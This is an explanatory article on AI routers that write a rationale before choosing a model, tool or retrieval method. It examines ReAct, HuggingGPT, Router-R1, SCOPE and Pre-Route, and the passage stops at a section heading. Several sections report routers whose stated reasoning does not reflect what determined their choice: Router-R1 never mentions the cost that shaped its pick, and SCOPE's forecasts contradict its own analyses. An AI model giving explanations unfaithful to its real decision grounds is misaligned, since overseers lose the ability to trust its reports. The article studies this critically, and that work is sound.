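# Does stating a reason before choosing an AI component make the choice more interpretable and robust?

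## Choosing a component, and what a stated reason could add

A router is the part of an AI system that decides which component will handle each request. A component can be anything the system can hand a request to: a language model, a tool such as a calculator or a search engine, an agent that carries out several steps by itself, or a processing method such as searching a long document instead of reading all of it. It can also be an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a shared base model in one field.

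Systems use routers because no component is best at everything and the strongest ones tend to be the most expensive. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a dozen routers over the same pool of 18 language models, from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Always using the largest model gave an average score of 38.72 across text, memory, vision and time-series tasks. The best of the trained routers averaged 45.46 because smaller models solved many queries that the largest one failed, though no router was best on every kind of task.

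Many routers are black-box classifiers that score each component for a request using learned weights a person cannot interpret. Since 2022, other routers have used a language model that writes out its reasons before naming a component. This written reasoning is called a rationale, or a chain of thought when it proceeds step by step. People who build these systems expect the rationale to show why the router made its choice and the choice to be more reliable on unfamiliar requests, but either expectation could be right while the other is wrong.

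### One request, three models

Suppose that a company's help desk runs three language models: a small general one that costs 0.1 cents per request, one tuned for mathematics at 0.4 cents, and a large one at 2 cents. A customer writes that the invoice charges 1,240 euros, whereas the contract says 1,100 euros plus 12 per cent tax, and asks which is right. (The contract comes to 1,232 euros, so the invoice is 8 euros too high.)

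In the scheme that Feng and colleagues use to describe routers, a classifier uses one encoder to turn the request into a list of numbers and another to do the same for each model, drawing on its size, price or record on past requests. A scoring function combines the two and predicts how well each model would answer. A decision rule then picks a model, aiming to maximise the quality of the answer minus λ times its cost, where λ is the weight given to each cent. Suppose the predicted qualities are 0.62 for the small model, 0.88 for the mathematics model and 0.91 for the large one, and λ is 0.05. The final scores are then 0.615, 0.86 and 0.81, so the request goes to the mathematics model. If λ were zero, it would go to the large model.

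An operator can see from these numbers that the choice was close, since first and second place differ by only 0.05. Over thousands of requests, the operator can also check whether a predicted quality of 0.88 goes with success in 88 per cent of cases, and can calculate the effect of price directly. But nothing in the log connects the 0.88 to any feature of the request. The percentage, the euro sign or the length of the message may have produced it. If the mathematics model later answers a contract law question badly, and that question contained a sum, the operator has to find the cause by changing the request piece by piece and rerunning the router.

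If a language model does the routing instead, it might write, "The question needs a simple percentage calculation, and the contract terms need no interpretation. The mathematics model can do this at a fifth of the large model's price," and then name the mathematics model. The operator can check this reason and disagree with it. If the contract contains a clause that caps the tax, the mistake is in "need no interpretation", and adding a line about such clauses to the router's instructions may fix it. But the operator no longer has the margin, and can't tell from two sentences whether the large model came close to being chosen.

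An auditor, unlike an engineer who is debugging, wants to know whether the system chooses on permissible grounds. For example, an auditor might worry that customers who write in broken English are sent to the cheapest model. The auditor can count how often this happens with either router. Rationales would help only if they mention the quality of a customer's English when it affects the router's choice.

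A router that uses a language model does not necessarily give a reason for its choice. Feng and colleagues describe fine-tuned language models that take the request and the candidates' names as input. The router uses the models' next-word probabilities directly as scores, so to the operator it is another black-box classifier.

Naming the chosen component is also no substitute for giving a reason, though the literature sometimes conflates the two. In *Adaptive Minds*, Shekar and Krishnan (2026) had a base model choose among adapters by reading short descriptions of them. They call this interpretable and auditable because every call to an adapter is a discrete, named action, unlike methods that blend the weights of several adapters. With 30 adapters and 60 hand-curated requests, the router chose acceptably 98.3 per cent of the time, against 31.7 per cent for keyword matching. But Shekar and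 Krishnan turned off the model's thinking mode for this test and did not compare the router with a trained classifier, so the result is not evidence that writing out a reason helps. The log of named adapters shows an operator which expert answered, but a classifier that picks one component at a time leaves the same kind of log.

### ChatGPT's automatic switching

ChatGPT shows how a router that gives no reasons can leave even a specialist guessing how it works. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its *Model Release Notes* presented the model as "a single auto-switching system" within ChatGPT. A router sent some messages to a fast model and others to one that reasons at length before answering. Complaints came within days. Fortune (2025) quoted the cofounder of an AI sales company: "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist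 at the University of Illinois who co-wrote *LLMRouter*, told the magazine he believed the router sometimes sent parts of a single query to different models, but he could not confirm it.

OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing. In October 2025 it wrote in its release notes that the router had also been switching to a reasoning model when a conversation turned sensitive, for example when a user seemed to be in severe distress, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. A user could not tell from the model's name alone whether a hard question, a worrying phrase or a bug had caused a switch.

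OpenAI has since removed much of the automatic switching. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that OpenAI ended it for users of the Free plan and the low-priced Go plan in a note dated 11 December 2025. In 2026, while GPT-5.5 was current, OpenAI still described an "Auto" entry in the menu for Enterprise customers that switched between the fast and the reasoning model. By the autumn, most people were choosing for themselves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Plus and Pro subscribers set a thinking level with a slider, and Free and Go users can select "Think" for harder questions. ChatGPT may still move someone to another model when an allowance runs out, but the rule for that switch is public.

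ChatGPT still makes some choices automatically. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, ChatGPT can add reasoning on the Business plan while the fast setting stays selected. This may use up the customer's reasoning allowance, and a setting controls the behaviour. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, the fast setting in those workspaces no longer switches upwards automatically unless the customer has set up specialised medical routing, though older models may still route requests for safety or personal finance. The model names behind these settings change quickly. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, reported on 24 November 2026 that OpenAI was rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 for ordinary chats.

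### ReAct and HuggingGPT

The practice of writing reasons before acting goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Earlier work had prompted language models either to reason in text or to issue actions such as a search command. *ReAct* combined the two by letting the model write free text as one of its possible actions at each step. This text, called a thought, changes nothing in the outside world, but the model reads it before its next step, so it can affect what the model does. The researchers prompted PaLM-540B, a Google language model, with a few hand-written examples of this pattern, and for comparison they removed the thoughts from the same examples. The table combines their results with figures from a blog post by Yao and Cao (2022), also titled *ReAct*.

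| Test | Task | Actions only | Thoughts and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | answer questions that need several Wikipedia passages | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| Fever | check claims against Wikipedia | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| ALFWorld | complete household tasks in a text game | 45 | 71 |
| WebShop | find products on a simulated shopping site | 30.1 | 40 |

The gains were about two points on the Wikipedia tasks and large in the game and the shop. The gains also depended on the model. When the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM were only prompted, ReAct did worst of the four methods on HotpotQA. It became the best only after the researchers fine-tuned the models on 3,000 examples.

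Later work has disputed where the gains come from. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to a close resemblance between the prompt's examples and the task, not to the interleaving of thoughts with actions or the content of the thoughts. Even changes as small as swapping synonyms into the examples disrupted the results. All of this work used models that are now several generations old, but the best-known evidence for reasoning before acting has had a rival explanation since 2024.

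*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to the choice of a model. It used ChatGPT to split a request into tasks and assign each one to a specialised model on Hugging Face, a public repository. For each task, the system discards models of the wrong type, ranks the rest by downloads, and puts the descriptions of the top few into a prompt. ChatGPT must then reply with an "id" field for the chosen model and a "reason" field, which the prompt describes as "your detail reason for the choice".

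So ChatGPT gives its reason after choosing a model. A language model produces text from left to right, and each word can depend only on the words before it, so a reason written after the model's id cannot have improved the choice. The reason might still correctly explain the choice, but it would be incomplete, because the download ranking had removed most candidates before ChatGPT saw the list.

Shen and colleagues asked human experts to judge the system on 130 requests, and with GPT-3.5 in control, 93.89 per cent of its model selections passed. Their ablations (experiments that change or remove one part of a system to measure its contribution) varied the examples used for planning tasks but left the reason field unchanged. The system gave its reason after choosing a model. With a one-line change to the prompt, the reason would have come first and could have affected the choice. Later routers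 such as Router-R1 put the reasoning before the choice and train it.

### Two claims and how to tell them apart

The interpretability claim is that someone who reads the rationale learns why the router made its choice. The robustness claim is that writing the rationale leads to better choices on requests that are new, misleading or ambiguous. Yao and colleagues made both claims for ReAct, saying that people can "inspect reasoning traces to understand the decision basis of model actions" and that the method generalises well to new tasks from one to six examples. Their comparison of success rates is relevant only to robustness. A rationale could improve the router's choice and still omit something that influenced it, and a completely accurate rationale could accompany a choice that is no better than a classifier's.

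Judging whether a stated reason makes a choice more interpretable requires three terms. A rationale is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. It is *faithful* if it reports what actually determined the choice. *Simulatability* is how well someone who has read a model's explanation can predict the model's choices on other inputs.

In the invoice example, the two sentences about a percentage calculation would seem plausible to most readers. But if the router had learned in training to send every message with a euro sign to the mathematics model, this rationale would be unfaithful, because the calculation would have had no bearing on the choice. The rationale would also mislead readers about other cases. If a user asked for a Polish translation of a notice about a €50 refund, a reader of the rationale would expect the router to pick one of the general models, but it would pick the mathematics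 model again.

A rationale can also support simulatability without being faithful. At a help desk where nearly every message with a euro sign involves a calculation, the unfaithful rationale would predict the router's choices quite well until the mix of requests changed. A faithful rationale may also be implausible. "The mathematics model came first in the list" is a poor reason for a choice, but an operator would want to know if it were the true one.

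Checking the facts in a rationale does not show whether the rationale is faithful. Yao and colleagues read 50 of ReAct's correct HotpotQA runs and found invented facts or faulty reasoning in 6 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent for chain of thought without searching. This is a good result for accuracy, but it does not show whether the accurate thoughts led the model to search for one page instead of another.

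The robustness claim needs dividing as well, because a router can be robust in one respect and fragile in another:

- *New requests and new components.* The help desk starts to receive questions about customs duties, or adds a fourth model. A router that reads descriptions can consider the newcomer at once, which Shen and colleagues count among the advantages of their design. A classifier usually needs some record of how the new model performs.
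- *Misleading or irrelevant details.* The customer adds that the sum is "trivial", or mentions a daughter who studies law. Neither remark changes which model is right, so neither should change the choice.
- *Ambiguity.* The customer writes only "Can you check this?" and attaches the contract. More than one model might be suitable, or the router may need to ask what the customer wants checked.

Ambiguity also makes scoring harder. Several of the adapters in Adaptive Minds overlap, including three for mathematics, and Shekar and Krishnan counted any adapter from a set of valid ones as correct. This rule is sensible when several components would work, but it gives no information about requests where the router lacks what it needs to choose.

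### What writing the reason first makes possible

A little probability makes the relation between reason and choice exact. Let x be everything the router reads, including the request, the descriptions of the candidates and the order in which they appear. Let z be the rationale and c the choice. When the router writes z first, the probability of a given choice is

p(c | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(c | x, z)

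The sum runs over all the rationales the router might write. Each term is the probability of a rationale times the probability of the choice given that rationale and the request. Because the second factor depends on x as well as z, the router can base its choice directly on the request, regardless of the rationale it has written. In HuggingGPT, the router draws c from p(c | x) before writing z, so the stated reason cannot influence the choice.

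Suppose two routers receive the invoice request. Both write a rationale about arithmetic 70 per cent of the time and one about reading contracts 30 per cent of the time. The first router picks the mathematics model with probability 0.95 after the arithmetic rationale and 0.15 after the contract rationale, which gives 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.71 overall. The second picks it with probability 0.71 after either rationale. Someone who counts only the choices cannot tell the routers apart, but someone who replaces an arithmetic rationale with a contract rationale and keeps the request the same can. The first router's probability of picking the mathematics model falls from 0.95 to 0.15, while the second's stays at 0.71 because its rationale, however sensible it sounds, does not affect its choice.

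ReAct reports a small intervention of this kind. In one ALFWorld game, the model failed after writing a thought with an invented fact. A person edited two of the thoughts, and the model then completed the task. So written thoughts can affect later actions, at least in that game, but one repaired run cannot show how often they do.

A rationale can influence a choice without being faithful. Suppose the mathematics model is first in the list of candidates, and this position makes the first router more likely to write about arithmetic, which in turn shapes its choice. An experimenter who edits the rationale will find that it strongly affects the choice, yet the order of the list, which changed the outcome, appears nowhere in it. To catch this, the experimenter has to change the order, see whether the choice changes, and then look for any mention of the order in the rationale.

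Influence doesn't guarantee robustness either, because a bad reason written first can spoil a choice, just as a good one can correct it. If a stray remark about a daughter who studies law prompts the contract rationale, the first router will probably choose the wrong model as a result, while the second will choose the model it would have chosen anyway.

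## Router-R1 and SCOPE: routers trained to reason before choosing a model

HuggingGPT used a language model without further training and asked for the reason after the choice. Two later routers, Router-R1 and SCOPE, write the reason first. They were also trained on thousands of questions, so their successes and failures in training shaped the text they write as well as the choice. Router-R1 reasons and then names a model, while SCOPE writes a forecast of how each candidate will perform and a formula makes the choice. Both papers report that their routers work with models not seen in training, and both present the written text as a gain in interpretability.

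### One run of Router-R1

*Router-R1* (Zhang, Feng and You, 2025) uses a language model with 3 billion parameters as its router, with one version built on Qwen and another on Llama. For each question, the router can make up to four calls to a pool of six larger models. Its prompt briefly describes each model and tells the router to reason before every call about why it needs outside information and which model best suits the query. The router writes out its reasoning, names a model and sends it a question. The reply is added to the router's context, and the router can then reason again, make another call or answer.

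In one of the printed runs, the question is which film's director died earlier, *To See or Not to See* or *Prince* (1969). The router first writes that it does not know the directors or when they died and must ask a specialised model. It sends the whole question to LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct. The reply says that Lekh Tandon directed *Prince* and died in October 2017, but contains nothing on the other film. The router writes that it will "consult another specialized language model" and then calls the same one again. The second reply says that Biren Nag directed *To See or Not to See* and died in August 2018, about ten months after Tandon. In its last thought, the router writes that Nag died later and concludes from this that the director of *To See or Not to See* died earlier. It answers *To See or Not to See*, which is the expected answer.

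This run shows why the router queried another model, but neither thought gives a reason for choosing that model out of the six, although the prompt required one. The final answer also contradicts the dates the router had just repeated.

### What the reward pays for

Zhang and colleagues trained the router by reinforcement learning: the router attempts a question, a formula scores the whole run, and training makes high-scoring runs more likely. The score is

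r = R_format + (1 − α) · R_outcome + α · R_cost

R_outcome is 1 if the final answer matches the expected one exactly and 0 if it does not. R_cost lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the called models get larger and their replies longer. R_format is 0 for a well-formed run and −1 for a malformed one, in which case the other two terms are not counted. The weight α sets how much R_cost counts, and α is zero in the main experiments.

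The format check requires a run to begin with a thinking block and end with exactly one answer, and every call must contain a valid model name and a question. No term in the formula depends on what the thinking block contains. With α at zero, a training run like the one about the two directors would have scored 1, the maximum.

Training shapes the text indirectly. It reinforces whatever tends to come before right answers, so thoughts that help the router should become more common, along with any that merely accompany them. A separate penalty keeps the router's output statistically close to a reference model's, which favours fluent, ordinary-sounding prose. Neither mechanism rewards the router for stating what determined its choice of model.

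When Zhang and colleagues gave cost some weight in the reward, the router learned to call the 8-billion-parameter Llama first and the 70-billion-parameter one only if the first reply didn't help. One test question asked for the radiographic term for the dense bone of a tooth socket. The router wrote that both Llama models are strong in "multilingual and complex reasoning tasks" and then called the smaller one. That statement gives no reason to prefer the smaller model. The cost reward favours it, but the router never mentions cost, and the descriptions in its prompt contain no prices. The router's text better explains why it calls a second model. In another run, the small model could not provide information about two films, and the router wrote that it was turning to another model for that reason.

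### Where Router-R1's lead comes from

Zhang and colleagues tested Router-R1 on seven sets of factual questions, four of which require combining several facts. They used 500 questions from each set except the smallest, which has about 120. On average, Router-R1 gave the exact expected answer 41.6 per cent of the time in its Qwen version and 40.9 per cent in its Llama version. The corresponding figures were 31.4 and 32.4 per cent for RouterDC, the best of the trained classifiers, and 33.8 and 35.0 per cent for always calling the largest model. The training questions came from only two of the seven sets, so the lead extends to new sets of similar questions.

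But Router-R1 differs from the classifiers in more than its rationale. A classifier in this comparison makes one call, and an untrained 3-billion-parameter model then uses the reply to write the answer. Router-R1 can make four calls, rephrase the question between them and combine the replies, and reinforcement learning has trained the same small model to write the final answer. Isolating the effect of the rationale would require a second router trained with the same calls and reward but without the thinking text, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

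Their comparisons do narrow the possibilities. Making several calls is not enough by itself, since an untrained Qwen model that split each question into parts and assigned each part to a model averaged only 28.8 per cent. Trained reasoning is not enough either. Search-R1, which alternates reasoning with calls to a search engine and also learns by reinforcement, reached 29.1 per cent. The table averages results across the four question sets on which Zhang and colleagues also measured cost. They calculated cost, in arbitrary units, by multiplying each called model's price rate by the length of its reply.

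| Method (Qwen version) | Exact answers (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always call the largest model | 30.1 | 19.5 |
| Untrained model picks one model | 29.3 | 19.5 |
| RouterDC | 25.6 | 45.6 |
| GraphRouter, another trained classifier | 24.3 | 25.5 |
| Untrained model splits the question | 24.2 | 233.5 |
| Router-R1, α = 0 | 39.0 | 134.6 |
| Router-R1, α = 0.6 | 38.9 | 116.0 |
| Router-R1, α = 0.7 | 27.2 | 27.0 |

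Between α = 0.6 and α = 0.7, Router-R1's spending drops by three quarters and its accuracy by almost 12 points. At the lower spending level, it is still slightly more accurate than the two classifiers, but less accurate than always calling the largest model, which also costs less. The router writes its thoughts at both settings, so writing them is not enough to keep it in the lead when it spends much less on calls.

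Zhang and colleagues also observe that without a cost reward, the setting used for the main results, the router converges on always calling the 70-billion-parameter Llama. If it calls the same model for every question, its reasoning about which model suits the question cannot explain much of its advantage. The reasoning may still help the router decide whether to call a model at all, what to ask and how to interpret the reply.

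The same habit makes the test with new models hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues added two models to the pool after training, with descriptions but no retraining, and average accuracy on four question sets rose from 45.8 to 46.3 per cent. A half-point gain on 2,000 questions is well within sampling error, and a router that ignored both new models would also have scored about the same. Zhang and colleagues don't report the share of calls that went to the new models. GraphRouter's accuracy also changed little, from 34.4 to 34.5 per cent.

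Router-R1 did badly on other kinds of request. *LLMRouter*, which Zhang and You co-wrote with Feng and colleagues, compared routers across text, memory, vision and time-series tasks. Router-R1 averaged 22.30, while always using the smallest model scored 37.94 and a simple classifier that looks up the most similar past queries scored 41.30. Another router that makes several calls, but picks each model by looking up similar queries, did about as badly as Router-R1, at 23.20. Feng and colleagues point to the 3-billion-parameter model that all their multi-call routers used to split up questions and merge the replies. If they are right, Router-R1's low score reflects that model's weakness at writing final answers more than bad choices of model, and is no fairer a test of the rationale than Router-R1's original lead was.

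### SCOPE's forecasts

In *Models Under Scope*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the reasoning from the choice. Their router, SCOPE, predicts for one candidate model at a time whether that model would answer the request correctly and how long its answer would be.

The predictions draw on a record of each model's behaviour. Cao and colleagues selected 250 questions across the sciences and humanities, ran every model on them, and stored whether each answer was right and how many tokens it used. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and providers charge by the token.) A new model only has to be run once on these questions before SCOPE can consider it. For one large model, Cao and colleagues estimate that this takes about a thirty-eighth of the computation needed to label a full training set and train a classifier on it.

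When a request arrives, a small embedding model finds the five most similar questions among the 250. SCOPE, a fine-tuned language model with 4 billion parameters, then reads the request, a candidate model's name and that model's results on the five questions. It writes an analysis, then predicts how long the candidate's answer will be and whether it will be correct. It repeats this for every candidate, using an average of 239 tokens each. For a pool of seven models, the predictions take about 1,670 tokens per request, plus the chosen model's answer. Running all seven models and comparing their answers takes about 19,200 tokens.

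One test question was to simplify (3 + i)/(1 + i). The five most similar questions were only loosely related to it, and SCOPE's analysis lists their topics as ellipses, probability, calculus, tax law and logic. According to the analysis for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, the model failed on the ellipse and probability questions, but the new question is more direct and has a standard method. SCOPE predicted that Nova would answer correctly in 400 tokens, and Nova answered correctly in 342.

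An operator can check every step of that argument against the record. Cao and colleagues go further, claiming in their paper that the rationale ensures the estimates are "causally derived from observed behavioral patterns", and the *SCOPE* model card describes the system as "explainable". Writing the analysis first lets it shape the forecast but does not ensure that it does. The prompt also includes the candidate's name, so SCOPE could have learned which models in its training data are generally strong or weak, and could forecast from the name regardless of what it writes about the five questions. Cao and colleagues did not test for this by editing the rationales or hiding the names.

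### From forecasts to a choice

The forecasts go into a utility formula, and the candidate with the highest utility gets the request:

U = α · ŷ + (1 − α) · (1 − ĉ)^γ

Here ŷ is 1 if SCOPE predicts that the model will answer correctly and 0 if not. The predicted cost ĉ is calculated from the predicted length and the model's price, on a logarithmic scale from 0 for the cheapest candidate to 1 for the most expensive. The user sets α, which is the weight on accuracy in SCOPE but the weight on cost in Router-R1. The exponent γ makes the formula penalize expensive models more when the user cares more about saving money.

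In a simplified example with γ set to 1, two of the models in a larger pool are A, which is expensive, and B, which is cheap. SCOPE predicts that A will be right and B wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted correctness ŷ | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted cost ĉ | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Utility at α = 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| Utility at α = 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

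The request goes to A at α = 0.6 and to B at α = 0.2, with the switch at about α = 0.41. SCOPE's own rule for the exponent, γ = 1 + 2(1 − α), gives 1.8 and 2.6 at these two settings and doesn't change either choice.

Neither rationale changes between the two settings. The rationales can explain why SCOPE expects A to succeed and B to fail, but not why it sent a request to a model it expected to fail. To explain that, an operator needs α and the costs. These numbers can be logged, so SCOPE's choices are easier to explain with the whole system in view than from the rationales alone. Another router, Routesplain, builds its explanations directly from the quantities that determine its choices.

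SCOPE also applies a correction that the example leaves out. It computes a second utility from each candidate's actual results on the retrieved questions, giving more weight to the questions most like the request, and blends this with the first utility at a weight of 10 to 20 per cent. The correction matters most at α = 1, the setting that gives SCOPE its best accuracy. At that setting the cost term drops out and the forecast contributes only a 1 or a 0, so all the candidates expected to succeed tie. The correction breaks the tie in favour of the model with the best weighted record. In such a case the rationales narrow the set of candidates, but the final choice depends on an average that appears in none of them. Cao and colleagues found that, without any correction, the router tended to jump between very cheap and very expensive models and neglect mid-priced ones.

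### Rationales written with the outcome known

SCOPE learned to write its analyses from a teacher, another language model. According to Cao and colleagues' slides for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, the teacher "sees the query and the realized outcome" and then "writes a concise rationale justifying it". They call this hindsight distillation. SCOPE was trained to write the same kind of rationale and then predict the outcome, without seeing the outcome first. One benefit was shorter analyses, since the untrained model's averaged 2,355 tokens, about ten times as many as the trained model's.

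A teacher that knows the answer does not have to work it out. Suppose a model got three of five similar questions right. If it also got the new one right, the teacher can cite the three successes and call the new question similar to them. If it got the new one wrong, the teacher can cite the two failures. Both texts would read well, and neither would record how anyone could have known the outcome beforehand. A student trained on thousands of such texts learns what a justification sounds like. It may also learn something true about which past results matter, because over many examples the outcomes do depend on a model's abilities. (Pre-Route, which chooses between searching a document and reading all of it, instead learned from data that its developers had filtered.)

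SCOPE's own rationales could still be accurate despite this origin, because SCOPE writes its analysis before its forecast and without knowing the outcome. In a second round of training, Cao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward correct forecasts of success and reasonably close forecasts of length. The reward also depends on the format of the output but, as with Router-R1, not on the content of the reasoning. An analysis therefore may not report what led to the forecast, and some of the printed examples suggest that it does not.

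In three cases, SCOPE's forecast seems to contradict its analysis. For GPT-OSS-20B on a question about burning propane, the analysis cites the model's accuracy on two similar multi-step problems, "suggesting it might perform well", and adds that the clear answer options might help, but SCOPE predicts failure. For Qwen3-14B on a question about a charged ring, the analysis describes the question as similar to two that the model had handled well and mentions only a risk of error, but SCOPE again predicts failure. In the third case, the analysis describes Llama-3.3-70B as having done well on one of five questions and struggled with the others, but SCOPE predicts success.

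All three forecasts were right. Someone who had read only the analysis would probably have guessed the opposite in each case, so the forecast must have relied on other information, perhaps the model's name or the record itself. Cao and colleagues print 13 such examples, one for each model in their data, and all 13 forecasts are correct. This selection can't show how common the mismatch is, but it does show that SCOPE's forecast need not follow from its analysis.

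### Forecasts with and without the reasoning

Cao and colleagues also trained a version of SCOPE on the same data with the rationales removed, which provides a comparison that Router-R1 lacks. This version reads the same records but gives its forecast without first writing a rationale.

| Subject | Correct forecasts with reasoning (%) | Without reasoning (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
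| Engineering | 78.7 | 71.0 | +7.7 |
| Physics | 79.9 | 74.3 | +5.6 |
| Mathematics | 69.9 | 72.5 | −2.6 |
| History | 67.1 | 70.5 | −3.4 |
| Chemistry | 78.4 | 83.7 | −5.3 |
| All subjects, including others | 77.0 | 75.1 | +1.9 |

Reasoning improved forecasts of success in two of the five listed subjects and worsened them in three. Physics gained but mathematics and chemistry did not, which is not what we would expect if reasoning helped most where a forecast takes some working out. Cao and colleagues don't explain the pattern, and some of it may be chance. Reasoning also reduced the average error in forecasts of length from 1,739 tokens to 1,555, and history was the only listed subject where that error rose.

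Cao and colleagues do not state how many forecasts these percentages are based on, but the test set probably had 252 questions, which would give up to 3,276 forecasts across the 13 models in the data. Every routing accuracy they report for this set corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 252. For example, 75.00 per cent is 189 questions and 73.02 per cent is 184. They also describe the set as 5 per cent of their data and elsewhere mention 4,778 training questions, which fits a test set of 252.

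If the two versions had faced separate random samples of that size, the standard error of the difference between them would be

√(0.770 × 0.230 / 3,276 + 0.751 × 0.249 / 3,276) ≈ 0.0105

or 1.05 points. A difference of 1.9 points is 1.8 times as large, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.2 to 4.0 points, so on this calculation the gain does not clearly exceed sampling error.

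The true standard error could be lower or higher than this estimate. Both versions faced the same questions, and two models trained on the same data will often be right and wrong together, which makes the difference between them more certain. If exactly one version was right on 20 per cent of the forecasts, the standard error would drop to about 0.8 points and the gain would pass the threshold. But the 3,276 forecasts concern only 252 questions. A question that misleads one version about one model will tend to mislead it about others, so 13 forecasts on the same question carry less information than 13 on different ones. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 among them would raise the standard error from 0.8 to about 1.2 points. Determining whether the gain passes the threshold would require the individual forecasts. The figures for single subjects are even less certain, since with 300 forecasts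 in a subject, the first calculation would give a standard error of about 3.5 points.

The two versions may also differ in how they were trained. Headings in the appendix label the version without reasoning "SFT" (supervised fine-tuning) and the version with reasoning "RL-CoT" (reinforcement learning with a chain of thought). Cao and colleagues call reinforcement learning the main driver of predictive accuracy. If only the reasoning version received it, some or all of the 1.9 points could come from the extra training. However, the main text mentions only the removal of the rationales, so the labels may not reflect a difference in training.

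Other parts of the design made a much larger difference. Before fine-tuning, 59.4 per cent of the base model's forecasts were correct when it reasoned over the five records, and 56.7 per cent when it did not reason. Without the records, it scored 53.5 per cent with reasoning and 54.3 per cent without, so reasoning helped only when the model had evidence to use. Training added around 18 points with or without a rationale.

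Better forecasts don't necessarily lead to better choices, because the formula and the correction come between the forecast and the choice. Cao and colleagues also compared the two versions as complete routers by plotting accuracy against cost at a range of settings, and the version with reasoning was more accurate at the same cost throughout. However, the plot covers only one pair of trained models, and with 252 questions, a gap of one percentage point is only two or three questions. Cao and colleagues describe SCOPE's lead over GraphRouter on this set as clear, but the difference is five questions (189 correct versus 184).

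### New models and harder questions

The strongest evidence for SCOPE's robustness comes from a second test, in which both the models and the type of question were new. The test used four models that were absent from SCOPE's training: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. The 250 test questions came from olympiad-style mathematics, a test of obscure facts and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Cao and colleagues retrained the competing classifiers on the new models' results from the 250 recorded questions. SCOPE received the same results as records to look up, with no further training.

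| Router | Correct answers (%) | Total cost ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 41.6 | 3.59 |
| Always the most expensive model | 41.2 | 11.89 |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | 40.4 | 11.79 |
| GraphRouter | 42.0 | 1.37 |
| SCOPE, α = 0.6 | 48.4 | 1.38 |
| SCOPE, α = 1 | 50.8 | 3.08 |

The retrained classifiers did no better than chance, while SCOPE at α = 0.6 beat GraphRouter by 6.4 points at almost exactly the same cost. At α = 1 its lead was 8.8 points, about twice the standard error for two samples of 250. The gain of up to 25.7 per cent reported in the paper's abstract is relative to the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. SCOPE answered 50.8 per cent of the questions correctly and Sonnet 40.4 per cent, a difference of 10.4 points.

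For a company that often adds models, this is a real advantage over a classifier trained on only 250 examples. It could come from the rationale, but it could equally come from SCOPE looking up a model's record on similar questions, which the version without reasoning also does. Cao and colleagues ran that version on at least some of the hard questions, since they print five of its forecasts, all correct. But they don't report how accurate its forecasts were across the hard questions, or how accurate the resulting model choices would have been.

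## Pre-Route: reasoning before choosing between retrieval and reading the whole document

In *Route Before Retrieve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used written reasoning to choose between two ways of answering a question about a long document. With retrieval, a search step picks out a few passages and a language model answers from those. With the long-context method, the model reads the whole document. Their router, Pre-Route, chooses before either method starts. They compared three ways of choosing: naming a method directly, reasoning freely first, and reasoning through prescribed steps.

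### Two ways to answer from a document

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models on 2,326 questions in *LaRA* and found that whether retrieval or reading the whole document works better depends on the model, the length of the text, the kind of question and the retrieval settings. Reading the whole document is generally more accurate but costs much more, according to the survey of earlier work in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026). At the prices Chen and colleagues use, reading a 100,000-token document costs 2.8 cents, while answering from retrieved passages costs less than a tenth of a cent.

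One of the paper's examples is the question of why Stella, a character in a novel, repeatedly thinks that her father will "kill" Miles. The retrieved passages mention that Miles was expelled from school and that his father will be angry, and an answer based on them scored 3 out of 4. The full text adds that Miles has been expelled before and that the family expects a lot of him, and an answer based on it scored 4.

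An earlier router, Self-Route, always tries retrieval first and reads the whole document only if the model replies "unanswerable". It stopped too early on the Stella question because the passages seemed sufficient. It also reads whole documents unnecessarily. When asked whether a paper discusses a certain topic, the model correctly replied that it does not, but Self-Route treated that reply as a failed retrieval and read the whole paper. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) describes another router that starts with retrieval, then switches to the whole document if the model's next-word probabilities are too spread out as it begins to answer. The operator can see a number for that spread, but the router doesn't state a reason for its choice.

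### The six steps

Pre-Route sees the question but not the document, apart from its opening lines. The rest of its input is cheap metadata: the title, the type of document and task, the length, the name and capacity of the answering model, and the retrieval settings. The prompt then asks the router to write a judgement on each of six points:

1. what type of question and document these are;
2. whether the relevant information is probably in one place or scattered;
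3. whether the document fits into the answering model's context window, the most text it can take in at once;
4. whether a keyword search could find the answer, or the model has to combine several parts;
5. whether the answering model is strong enough to reason over a long text;
6. which method is more efficient if the quality is likely to be similar.

The router then writes a short reflection and names a method. Chen and colleagues explain that it chose the whole document for the Stella question because "repeatedly" suggests evidence spread over several scenes, and the document fits in the context window.

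The prompt also contains decision rules. The router should prefer retrieval if the two methods are equally suitable or it is unclear which is better. It should choose reading the whole document only if the document fits and the question needs a synthesis that retrieval would probably miss.

### What counts as the right choice

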